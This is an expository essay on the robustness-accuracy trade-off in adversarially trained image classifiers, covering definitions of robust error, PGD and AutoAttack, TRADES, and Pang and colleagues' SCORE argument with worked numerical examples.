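# Whether the robustness-accuracy trade-off is an artifact of how robust error is defined

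## Adversarial examples and the loss of clean accuracy

Image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than classifiers without that training. The prevailing view is that this robustness-accuracy trade-off is inherent to robust classifiers. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They attributed much of the trade-off to how the field defines an error under attack, and they proposed another definition. Judging their argument requires some probability theory, a basic understanding of how people attack and train classifiers, and a realistic estimate of how much accuracy is lost.

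### Label probabilities

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and assigns a probability to each label y in a fixed set. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photographs, has ten labels, including cat, dog and truck. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which that answer matches the label in the dataset.

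The right label for an image is not always certain. For example, if we could collect many images identical to a blurred animal thumbnail x from the population behind the data, perhaps 70% would be labeled "cat" and 30% "dog". These percentages are the true label distribution at x, written p_d(y|x), where d stands for data. Most of the argument about definitions depends on this distribution, even though nobody can look it up for real photographs, because a dataset normally holds each image once, with one label.

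A classifier that always outputs the most likely label under p_d(y|x) is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other classifier using the same inputs can have higher clean accuracy over the whole population. It still mislabels the blurred thumbnail 30% of the time.

Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. A close relative, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two whole distributions p and q:

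KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ), summed over all labels y.

Suppose the true distribution for the thumbnail is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and the classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.1), or about −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154. It would be zero if the classifier output exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.116, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

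The average cross-entropy in the same example is 0.765. Of that, 0.154 is the KL divergence, and the remaining 0.611 comes from uncertainty in the labels, which no classifier can remove. Minimizing the cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence, so Pang and colleagues write the ordinary training objective as the expected KL divergence between p_d(y|x) and the classifier's output, which is smallest when the two are equal.

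The overconfident classifier in the example still predicts "cat", as the Bayes-optimal one does, so its clean accuracy at that point is as high as possible even though its probabilities are wrong. Matching the true distribution is a stricter requirement than predicting the most likely label.

### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an image x and may submit any x′ from a perturbation set B(x). In the most common setting, B(x) contains every image within ℓ∞ distance ε of x, meaning that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

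Computers usually store the red, green and blue values of a pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 CIFAR image this way, moving each in whichever direction most helps to cause a misclassification. A person will hardly notice the changes, but they can make an ordinary network fail almost completely. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack found within the limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 (a common network design, with numbers for its depth and width) at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

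On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard limit is 4/255. Some CIFAR-10 tests instead cap the overall Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 distance) at 0.5. Shifting every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 would far exceed that cap, since it gives a length of about 1.7. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the field chose its limits so that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the perturbation set, which is an important assumption about images.

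The main defense is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in the form that most later work uses:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the altered image with the highest loss for the current network. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those altered images. The attack is then repeated on the updated network. The label y is always that of the original image.

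Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts at a random point in B(x), then repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips any change that exceeds the limit. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a limit of 8.

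"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" already showed the trade-off. The wide version of its network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

### Telling real robustness from failed attacks

An attack may fail on an image because no adversarial example exists or because the attack is too weak to find one. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is intractable to compute in general. A defense that makes the usual attack fail without making the model more robust can appear to avoid the trade-off.

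Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed one way that PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network, dividing the raw outputs by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's answers. An improved version of cross-entropy PGD still left that network with 79.67% robust accuracy, while a more varied set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

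AutoAttack, now the standard test, is a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that avoids the rounding problem. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

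Among the CIFAR-10 models in their table for 8/255, six had clean accuracy above 90%, and all six lost at least 15 points of their reported robust accuracy. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Much of the robustness that had seemed to come with little loss of accuracy was due to a weakness in the attack.

RobustBench grew out of this experience. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: models with zero gradients, models with random outputs, and models that run an optimization loop for each prediction. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard is updated with the lower robust accuracy.

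### How much accuracy goes missing

Papers on robust models usually report the new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same kind. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) added this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. One set of references came from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and included the best ordinary model ever, the best as of the robust model's year, and the median. These comparisons mix the effect of robust training with differences in network design, since the best ordinary classifiers often use quite different designs. To separate the two, Bunzel also matched models by hand to the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a related one where no such figure existed.

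Of the 186 models, 90 had an exact match, 94 had a proxy, and two had no match. The gaps in the table are mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
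| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes instead of ten. Only the matched-architecture columns bear on the trade-off, and they show an average loss of clean accuracy of about 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

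The proxies are somewhat questionable. For CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses a WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34% accuracy, as a proxy for the far larger WideResNet-70-16. But WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, has a reference accuracy of 96.00%, so the proxy baseline is probably too low and slightly understates the loss of clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to be larger and in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the reference for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same 95.34% reference, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 with 60.86% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 comparison therefore appears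 to use a CIFAR-10 figure by mistake. The exact-match gap of 14.0 points is safer to use, though it is based on only ten models.

Even the exact matches are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, whose training recipes vary, and matched modified designs to the closest standard version.

The averages also cover models from 2018 to 2024, and the newer ones do better. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards have no entries dated after 2024. The top CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but stronger attacks have since reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

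How much clean accuracy the best robust models still lose depends on the baseline. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10, trained with 10 million synthetic images, at 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below Bunzel's reference for that architecture and 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard. As far as the listings indicate, neither ordinary network was trained with the synthetic images. Another entry, MixedNUTS, exceeds the leaderboard's ordinary network in clean accuracy, with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, but it combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one of a different design.

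Small networks lose much more clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which still treats the trade-off as an open problem, reports 54.10% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy for an established method on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18. Bunzel's reference clean accuracy for that network with ordinary training is 72.92%, nearly 19 points higher.

### From an observed gap to a necessary one

Nearly all robust classifiers measured so far show a gap in clean accuracy. Leaderboard results cannot establish whether every possible classifier must have this gap, since a better training method or a larger dataset might close it. A proof could, at least for the data it describes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple classification task in which the trade-off persists even with unlimited data, and in which the Bayes-optimal classifier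 itself is not robust. How closely photographs resemble this task is debatable.

A trade-off can also be unavoidable under one definition of error and absent under another, even with the same images and the same attacker. Under the rule used by both the leaderboard and this proof, a classifier errs at x′ if its answer there differs from the label of the original x. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's output at x′ with the true label distribution at x′ instead, a measure they call the self-consistent robust error (SCORE). Under SCORE, a classifier that reproduces the true distribution p_d(y|x) everywhere has no error.

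## Competing definitions of robust error

Researchers disagreed about what a classifier's output at a perturbed input should match well before Pang and colleagues proposed SCORE. To state the options exactly, suppose for now that every input x has a single correct label c(x), and let h(x) be the label that the classifier outputs. An attacker replaces x with some x′ from the perturbation set B(x). The classifier's output h(x′) can then count as an error in three ways:

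- h(x′) ≠ c(x): it differs from the correct label of the original input (the original-label definition, which RobustBench uses).
- h(x′) ≠ h(x): it differs from the classifier's own output on the original input, whether or not that output was right (the prediction-change definition).
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′): it differs from the correct label of the perturbed input (the perturbed-point definition).

Under each definition, the robust error is the probability that a random input x has at least one x′ in B(x) on which the classifier errs.

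Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing literature into these three groups and named the definitions corrupted-instance (original-label), prediction-change and error-region (perturbed-point). Liu (2026) uses the same names in a book chapter, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, and warns that researchers often confuse the definitions and so make claims that only seem to contradict each other. Liu's basic versions apply to a given perturbation, such as a particular kind of noise, rather than to the worst x′ in a set. Each also has a counterpart that measures the smallest change needed to cause an error.

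Diochnos and colleagues identified two conditions under which the definitions agree. If small changes never alter the correct label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the original-label and perturbed-point definitions are the same. If the classifier is also right on every unmodified input, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change definition is equivalent too. Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the true class and "irrelevant" otherwise. Only relevant perturbations can make the original-label and perturbed-point definitions give different results.

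### One classifier, three robust errors

Consider inputs made of two bits, with all four combinations equally likely. The correct label is 1 for the input 11 and 0 for the other three. The attacker may flip at most one bit.

A classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong only on 11, so its clean error is 25%. Its prediction-change error is zero because its output never changes. Its original-label error is 25% because 11 is the only input with an original label of 1. But its perturbed-point error is 75%, because the classifier is already wrong on 11 and an attacker can reach 11 from 01 or 10, though not from 00.

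A classifier that follows the correct rule exactly gets the opposite results:

| Classifier | Clean error | Original-label error | Prediction-change error | Perturbed-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Follows the correct rule | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

So the perfect classifier scores worse than a constant one under two of the three definitions. This is a small case of a result in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023). Suppose the correct rule outputs 1 only if k particular bits are all 1, inputs are uniformly random, and one bit may be flipped. The rule itself then has an original-label error of (k+1)/2^k, while the constant classifier's error is 1/2^k. With k = 10, these are about 1.1% and 0.1%, so the correct rule still scores worse, but the difference is small because few inputs are close to a change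 of label. The worst case is a parity rule, which depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so the correct rule has an original-label error of 100%, against 50% for a constant.

The original-label and prediction-change definitions can also make a bad classifier look robust. Suppose the correct label is 1 only if five particular bits are all 1, but a learned classifier outputs 1 only if those five and 45 irrelevant bits are all 1. About 25 of the 50 bits are 0 in a random input, so Diochnos and colleagues' formula gives an average of 25 flips to change the classifier's output. But an attacker can make the classifier wrong about the perturbed input by setting just the five relevant bits to 1, which takes 2.5 flips on average. The correct label is then 1, and the classifier almost always still outputs 0. Overlong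 rules like this are common with FIND-S, a textbook algorithm that starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a training example contradicts it.

### What each definition requires us to know

The perturbed-point definition never penalizes a correct classifier, but almost everyone uses the original-label definition, mostly because it requires only the labels already in the dataset. Computing the perturbed-point error requires the correct label of every x′, and nobody has labeled those inputs. Liu sets the perturbed-point definition aside for this reason. Diochnos and colleagues prefer to keep it as the definition of robust error and treat the other two as ways to approximate it.

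Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that the missing labels are a theoretical problem as well as a practical one. They call the original-label definition "constant in the ball", because the output must stay the same throughout B(x), and the perturbed-point definition "exact in the ball", because the output must be correct throughout B(x). They favor the exact-in-the-ball definition, but proved that it is demanding.

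Their simplest example is a population in which the first two bits of every input are equal. The correct label is either the first bit or the second, and no amount of training data can determine which, because the two rules agree on every input that occurs. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong there under one of them. Any classifier therefore has a perturbed-point error of at least 50% under at least one of the two rules.

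Gourdeau and colleagues extended this to a general theorem for inputs made of bits. Even if the attacker can flip only one bit, no learning algorithm can guarantee low perturbed-point error for every population from a reasonable number of random examples, unless the set of candidate rules is trivial (at most two rules, which disagree on every input). Gourdeau points out that Montasser and colleagues did obtain guarantees for every population under the original-label definition. A learner may therefore be unable to identify the perturbed-point definition's optimum from the training data, even though that optimum is the right one.

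A photograph may also lack a single correct label. We can replace c(x) with the most likely label under p_d(y|x), as Pang and colleagues do in their theory, or with the label recorded in the dataset, as benchmarks do. For the blurred thumbnail, a classifier that outputs "cat" has no error by the first standard and a 30% chance of error by the second.

When the most likely label is the standard, the original-label and perturbed-point errors are equal if that label is constant within B(x) for almost every data point x. Pang and colleagues consider this margin condition a reasonable assumption for images, so they accept how benchmarks count errors. They object to the losses that researchers minimize in training.

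### From counting errors to minimizing a loss

Training needs a smooth substitute for these counts, called a surrogate loss, because slightly changing a network's parameters θ usually changes none of its predicted labels.

For adversarial training, the surrogate is usually cross-entropy. With p_θ(y|x′) as the probability that the network gives to label y at x′, the loss of Mądry and colleagues becomes

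average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of −log p_θ(y|x′) ].

This is the smooth counterpart of the original-label definition. Pang and colleagues rewrite it in terms of whole distributions:

R_Madry(θ) = average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ].

In this form it's easier to see what the network should output. At every x′ in B(x), the target is the true label distribution at x. (SCORE has the true distribution at x′ in that place.)

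The two forms differ slightly because the attacker in the cross-entropy version picks x′ after learning the recorded label, while the attacker in the KL version must pick one x′ for the entire distribution. In the thumbnail example, with 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, suppose B(x) contains just two points. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at point a and 0.5 at point b. If the recorded label is "cat", the worst point is b, with a loss of 0.693. If it is "dog", the worst point is a, with a loss of 2.303. The average loss is 1.176. An attacker who must choose one point for both labels does best with a, where the average cross-entropy is 0.765 (a KL divergence of 0.154, as before).

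Pang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the order of operations but treat the two as one objective, arguing that gradient-based training can exchange sums and gradients. The equivalence seems to be approximate. In the example, the cross-entropy version trains the network at both a and b, while the KL version trains it only at a. This discrepancy disappears for images whose label is nearly certain.

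### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other widely used objective. Its method, TRADES, has an explicit setting for how much clean accuracy to give up.

Their theory covers two labels, −1 and +1. The network computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer, so it is right when f(x)·y is positive. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues split the original-label robust error into two parts:

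R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f).

The natural error R_nat is the clean error. The boundary error R_bdy is the probability that the network classifies x correctly but has a decision boundary within distance ε of x, so that an attacker can push x across it. No input falls into both groups, and every robust error belongs to one of them. For example, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%. The remaining 41.5 points are boundary error, at least as far as their PGD attack could find it. (CIFAR-10 has ten labels, but the same split applies.)

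Both parts are still counts, which Zhang and colleagues replace with a surrogate loss φ(f(x)·y), such as the hinge loss φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0). They require φ to be classification-calibrated, meaning that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher average loss than the best possible score. Without this property, minimizing the loss might not lead to the Bayes-optimal classifier.

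Their Theorem 3.1 also assumes that φ is never negative and that φ(0) is at least 1. Then, for any data distribution and any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + R_bdy(f)

≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of φ( f(x′)·f(x)/λ ) ].

R\*_nat is the lowest clean error any classifier can achieve, R_φ(f) is the network's average surrogate loss on unmodified inputs, and R\*_φ is the lowest possible value of that loss. The function ψ depends on φ, and its inverse converts excess loss into an upper limit on excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ is the identity function, so a loss 0.02 above the minimum guarantees a clean error at most 2 percentage points above the minimum.

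The first inequality follows from the split and the surrogate bound on the natural error. The second replaces the boundary error with a penalty. If x is close to the decision boundary, some x′ in B(x) has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign from f(x). The product f(x′)·f(x) is then zero or negative, where a loss φ such as the hinge loss is at least 1, so the penalty is at least as large as the error it replaces. The penalty does not depend on the label y, so it applies to all inputs on which the network's answer can change, whereas the boundary error involves only inputs that the network classifies correctly. The penalty is therefore a smooth version of the prediction-change error.

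Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is the best possible of its kind, meaning that some distribution and some classifier come arbitrarily close to it. This does not make it tight for real data. When they tested it on telling handwritten 1s from 3s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly double the quantity it was bounding.

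To get a training objective, they dropped ψ⁻¹ and minimized the sum of the two remaining terms. For more than two labels they replaced φ with cross-entropy and moved λ outside the loss, a step that they describe as heuristic and that the theorem does not cover. Pang and colleagues write the result with a general measure of difference between distributions. With KL divergence it is

average over x of [ KL( p_d(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x) ) + β · max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ].

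The weight β is 1/λ in the multi-label version of the TRADES objective. In the two-label version, λ is inside φ and rescales the product of the scores, so 1/λ is not simply a weight.

Each training step first uses PGD, as Mądry and colleagues do, to search for the x′ whose output differs most from the output at x. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the penalty is zero. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce the sum of the two terms.

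With a small β, the network concentrates on clean accuracy. With a very large one, it comes close to giving the same output everywhere, which is what happens in a toy problem with striped labels that Zhang and colleagues analyze. They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, attacked by 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255):

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
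|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduces clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. These figures cover one training method as its penalty grows, so they can't establish whether some other classifier would do better on both measures.

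The TRADES objective uses true labels only in its first term, and only at the original input. The penalty compares two outputs of the same network, p_θ(y|x) and p_θ(y|x′). Zhang and colleagues mention this as an advantage, since it allows the penalty to use unlabeled images. For a given network, the penalty therefore has the same value whether the true label distribution, p_d(y|x′), is constant across B(x) or varies.

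## The argument that the usual robust error penalizes the true distribution

Pang and colleagues argue that the usual loss creates the trade-off by keeping the same target throughout B(x). Their argument has five steps:

1. An accurate model is one whose output matches the true label distribution p_d(y|x).
2. A robust model is one with low robust error, as the usual loss measures it.
3. At every x′ in B(x), the usual loss is lowest when the output equals p_d(y|x).
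4. If the true distribution varies within B(x), a model that reproduces it exactly has a positive robust error, and some other model generally has a lower one.
5. So no model can be both as accurate and as robust as possible, and this conflict comes from the definition of robust error.

The first two steps are definitions. In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues call a model accurate if it has low standard error, their name for the ordinary training objective. The second step follows Mądry and colleagues, who proposed their objective both as a goal for an ideal robust classifier and as a measure of its robustness. Pang and colleagues call the fourth step a paradox because the true distribution is not the most robust model of itself. They describe the resulting mismatch as "one of the essential reasons" for the trade-off, so they don't claim it is the only one.

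They illustrate the fourth step with a simulation in which the input is a single number, the label is 0 or 1, and the attacker may move the input by up to 1. They chose the distribution themselves, so they knew p_d exactly, and drew 60,000 input-label pairs from it, which is enough in one dimension to make sampling error negligible. They then trained small networks with two hidden layers for 500 steps. The network trained with the usual loss still converged to probabilities that differ from p_d. The one trained with SCORE came close to p_d, and they attribute the small remaining difference to the network's limited capacity.

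The simulation compares probability curves and does not include classification accuracy for either network. A simulation was used partly because the minimizer of the usual loss is hard to derive even for simple distributions, but the derivation is short when there are only two inputs.

### A two-input example

Suppose the population has two equally likely inputs, a and b, and the attacker can turn either into the other. The true probability of label 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. KL(0.9‖0.6) denotes the divergence between two label distributions that give label 1 those probabilities.

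A model that reproduces the true distribution outputs 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. When the original input is a, the target stays at 0.9 even if the attacker changes the input, so the attacker maximizes the error by switching to b, where the error is KL(0.9‖0.6) = 0.226. When the original input is b, the attacker switches to a, where the error is KL(0.6‖0.9) = 0.311. The average, 0.269, is the usual robust error of the true distribution.

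If a model outputs 0.75 at both points, the attacker cannot increase its error. The model's error is KL(0.9‖0.75) = 0.072 for a and KL(0.6‖0.75) = 0.054 for b. The average is 0.063, less than a quarter of the true distribution's error.

No other model does better. Let q be any model's output at a. One option for the attacker is to leave a alone and turn b into a, so the robust error is at least

½·KL(0.9‖q) + ½·KL(0.6‖q) = constant − 0.75·ln q − 0.25·ln(1 − q).

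The derivative with respect to q is −0.75/q + 0.25/(1 − q). It is zero at q = 0.75, where the expression equals 0.063. The same reasoning applies to the output at b. So 0.063 is the lowest possible robust error, and a model reaches it only by outputting 0.75 at both points.

The size of the effect depends on how much the true distribution varies within the perturbation set. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the true distribution has a robust error of about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 for the best constant output, 0.98. If the true distribution were the same at both points, its robust error would be zero and there would be no conflict.

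Steps 3 and 4 are therefore correct, but "paradox" may be too strong a word. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a theorem that explains what the 0.75 means. For two labels, the lowest adversarial loss any classifier can reach equals the highest ordinary loss an attacker can force by moving the data before we choose the best classifier for it. In the example, the attacker can move every input to a. Of the inputs now at a, 75% have label 1, so 0.75 is the right probability to output.

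The true distribution at a is the probability of each label for an input that occurs naturally at a. The minimizer of the usual loss gives the probability of each *original* label for an input that an attacker may have moved there. These are different probabilities, so it is no contradiction that their values differ. Whether a robust classifier should estimate the second one is a separate question, on which Pang and colleagues have a reasonable argument.

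### From distorted probabilities to wrong labels

The constant output of 0.75 still predicts label 1 at both points, as the true distribution does. Both models have a clean accuracy of 75%, and their robust accuracy is also 75% because neither ever changes its prediction. A benchmark would give them the same score, even though their losses under the usual definition differ by a factor of four.

This exposes a gap between steps 4 and 5. "Accurate" in step 1 means having the right probabilities, but the trade-off concerns clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues' slides illustrate the trade-off with a fall from 95% under ordinary training to 85% under adversarial training. To explain that drop, the argument needs a further premise, that distorted probabilities cause wrong labels.

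One way for this to happen is for the most likely label to change within the perturbation set. If the true probability of label 1 at b were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the best constant output would be 0.65. The model would then predict label 1 at b, where label 0 is more likely, and its clean accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%. But Pang and colleagues accept the margin condition, which rules this out. Under that assumption, the distributions that the usual loss averages at a given x′ all favor the same label, and so does their average. (A theorem discussed later makes this precise.)

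The difference between labels and distributions is central to their diagnosis. They argue that the usual loss turns the margin condition into a requirement that the label *distribution* stay constant, which they call local invariance and regard as an "overcorrection towards smoothness." A small perturbation can make a photograph of a cat slightly more ambiguous, say from 95% to 85% cat, without turning it into a photograph of anything else. Local invariance rules out this change, though the margin condition allows it.

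*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a theoretical setting. It measures vulnerability to perturbations that leave an underlying score unchanged. The paper notes that this condition is stronger than leaving the label unchanged whenever different scores can produce the same label. Its measures are therefore lower bounds on a model's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks.

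Another way to test the missing premise is to use the theory of surrogate losses, which describes when minimizing a smooth loss also minimizes the number of errors. In ordinary classification, many common losses have this property for every population. Frank and Niles-Weed show that, under attack, a loss φ has it for every population only if some score α satisfies ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0). No convex loss meets this condition, so cross-entropy, which is convex as a function of the score, doesn't either.

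In their counterexample, both labels are equally likely everywhere in a small ball, and an attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. Suppose a classifier gives the center a tiny positive score and every other point an equally tiny negative score. As the scores shrink to zero, its loss approaches the minimum. But its robust error stays at 100%, because the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign. A classifier that gives every point the same label would have a robust error of 50%.

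Such populations seem unusual. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains that, if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that works for ordinary classification fails under attack only when the most robust classifier is not essentially unique. It is essentially unique if some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs at which the two labels are equally likely. So for most two-label populations, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, minimizing the usual loss leads to the lowest possible original-label robust error, no matter how distorted the probabilities are.

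This makes the fifth step hard to defend for ideal classifiers when the most likely label is constant within each perturbation set. The step could still hold for real networks, which learn from limited data and may make more mistakes when their targets are wrong.

### Whether the choice of loss matters

Pang and colleagues blame local invariance for the distortion, but their example also uses KL divergence, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If KL divergence were the cause, replacing it alone would remove the distortion.

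Squared error, the sum of squared differences between two label distributions, gives the same result in the two-input example. The true distribution has a robust error of 0.18 and the constant 0.75 has 0.045. Again 0.75 is the unique minimizer, because the mean of 0.9 and 0.6 has the lowest average squared difference from them. Ordinary Euclidean distance, without the square, does not single out 0.75, since every constant output between 0.6 and 0.9 has the same error, 0.212, but the true distribution still has twice as much. The problem therefore comes from the target, and as long as the target at x′ is the distribution at x, changing how the loss measures the difference will not make the true distribution optimal.

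A second possible weakness is the order in which the maximum over x′ and the average over labels are taken. The KL version of Pang and colleagues allows the attacker only one x′ for all labels, while the cross-entropy loss used in practice allows a different x′ for each label. Frank and Niles-Weed also define the adversarial loss with a separate maximum for each label, since they assume that the attacker knows the label.

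Pang and colleagues' exchange of sums and gradients is valid only for a fixed x′, and the KL and cross-entropy versions of the robust error can have different minimizers. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, label 1 has probability 1, 0.5 and 0 at these inputs respectively, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The attacker can reach −1 from either −2 or 0, so the best predicted probability of label 1 at −1 is a compromise, which is 5/6 in the KL version and 2/3 in the cross-entropy version.

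The exchange is not strictly legitimate, then, but correcting it strengthens their fourth step. An attacker who may choose a separate x′ for each label can always choose the same one, so no model's error is lower in the cross-entropy version. (This comparison subtracts the uncertainty in the labels, which is the same for every model.) A constant output has the same error in both, because the choice of x′ makes no difference. The true distribution can only lose ground:

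| Measure of the usual robust error | True distribution | Constant 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, one x′ for both labels | 0.269 | 0.063 |
| Cross-entropy, one x′ per label, minus label uncertainty | 0.460 | 0.063 |
| Squared error | 0.180 | 0.045 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.424 | 0.212 |

### Copied labels as label noise

A few months before Pang and colleagues, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) reached a similar diagnosis in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* while trying to explain robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, a network's robust error on test images starts to rise after a certain amount of adversarial training. Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original image. Dong, Liu and Shang argue that if the perturbation has changed the true label distribution, some of these labels are wrong, and the network is learning from noisy data.

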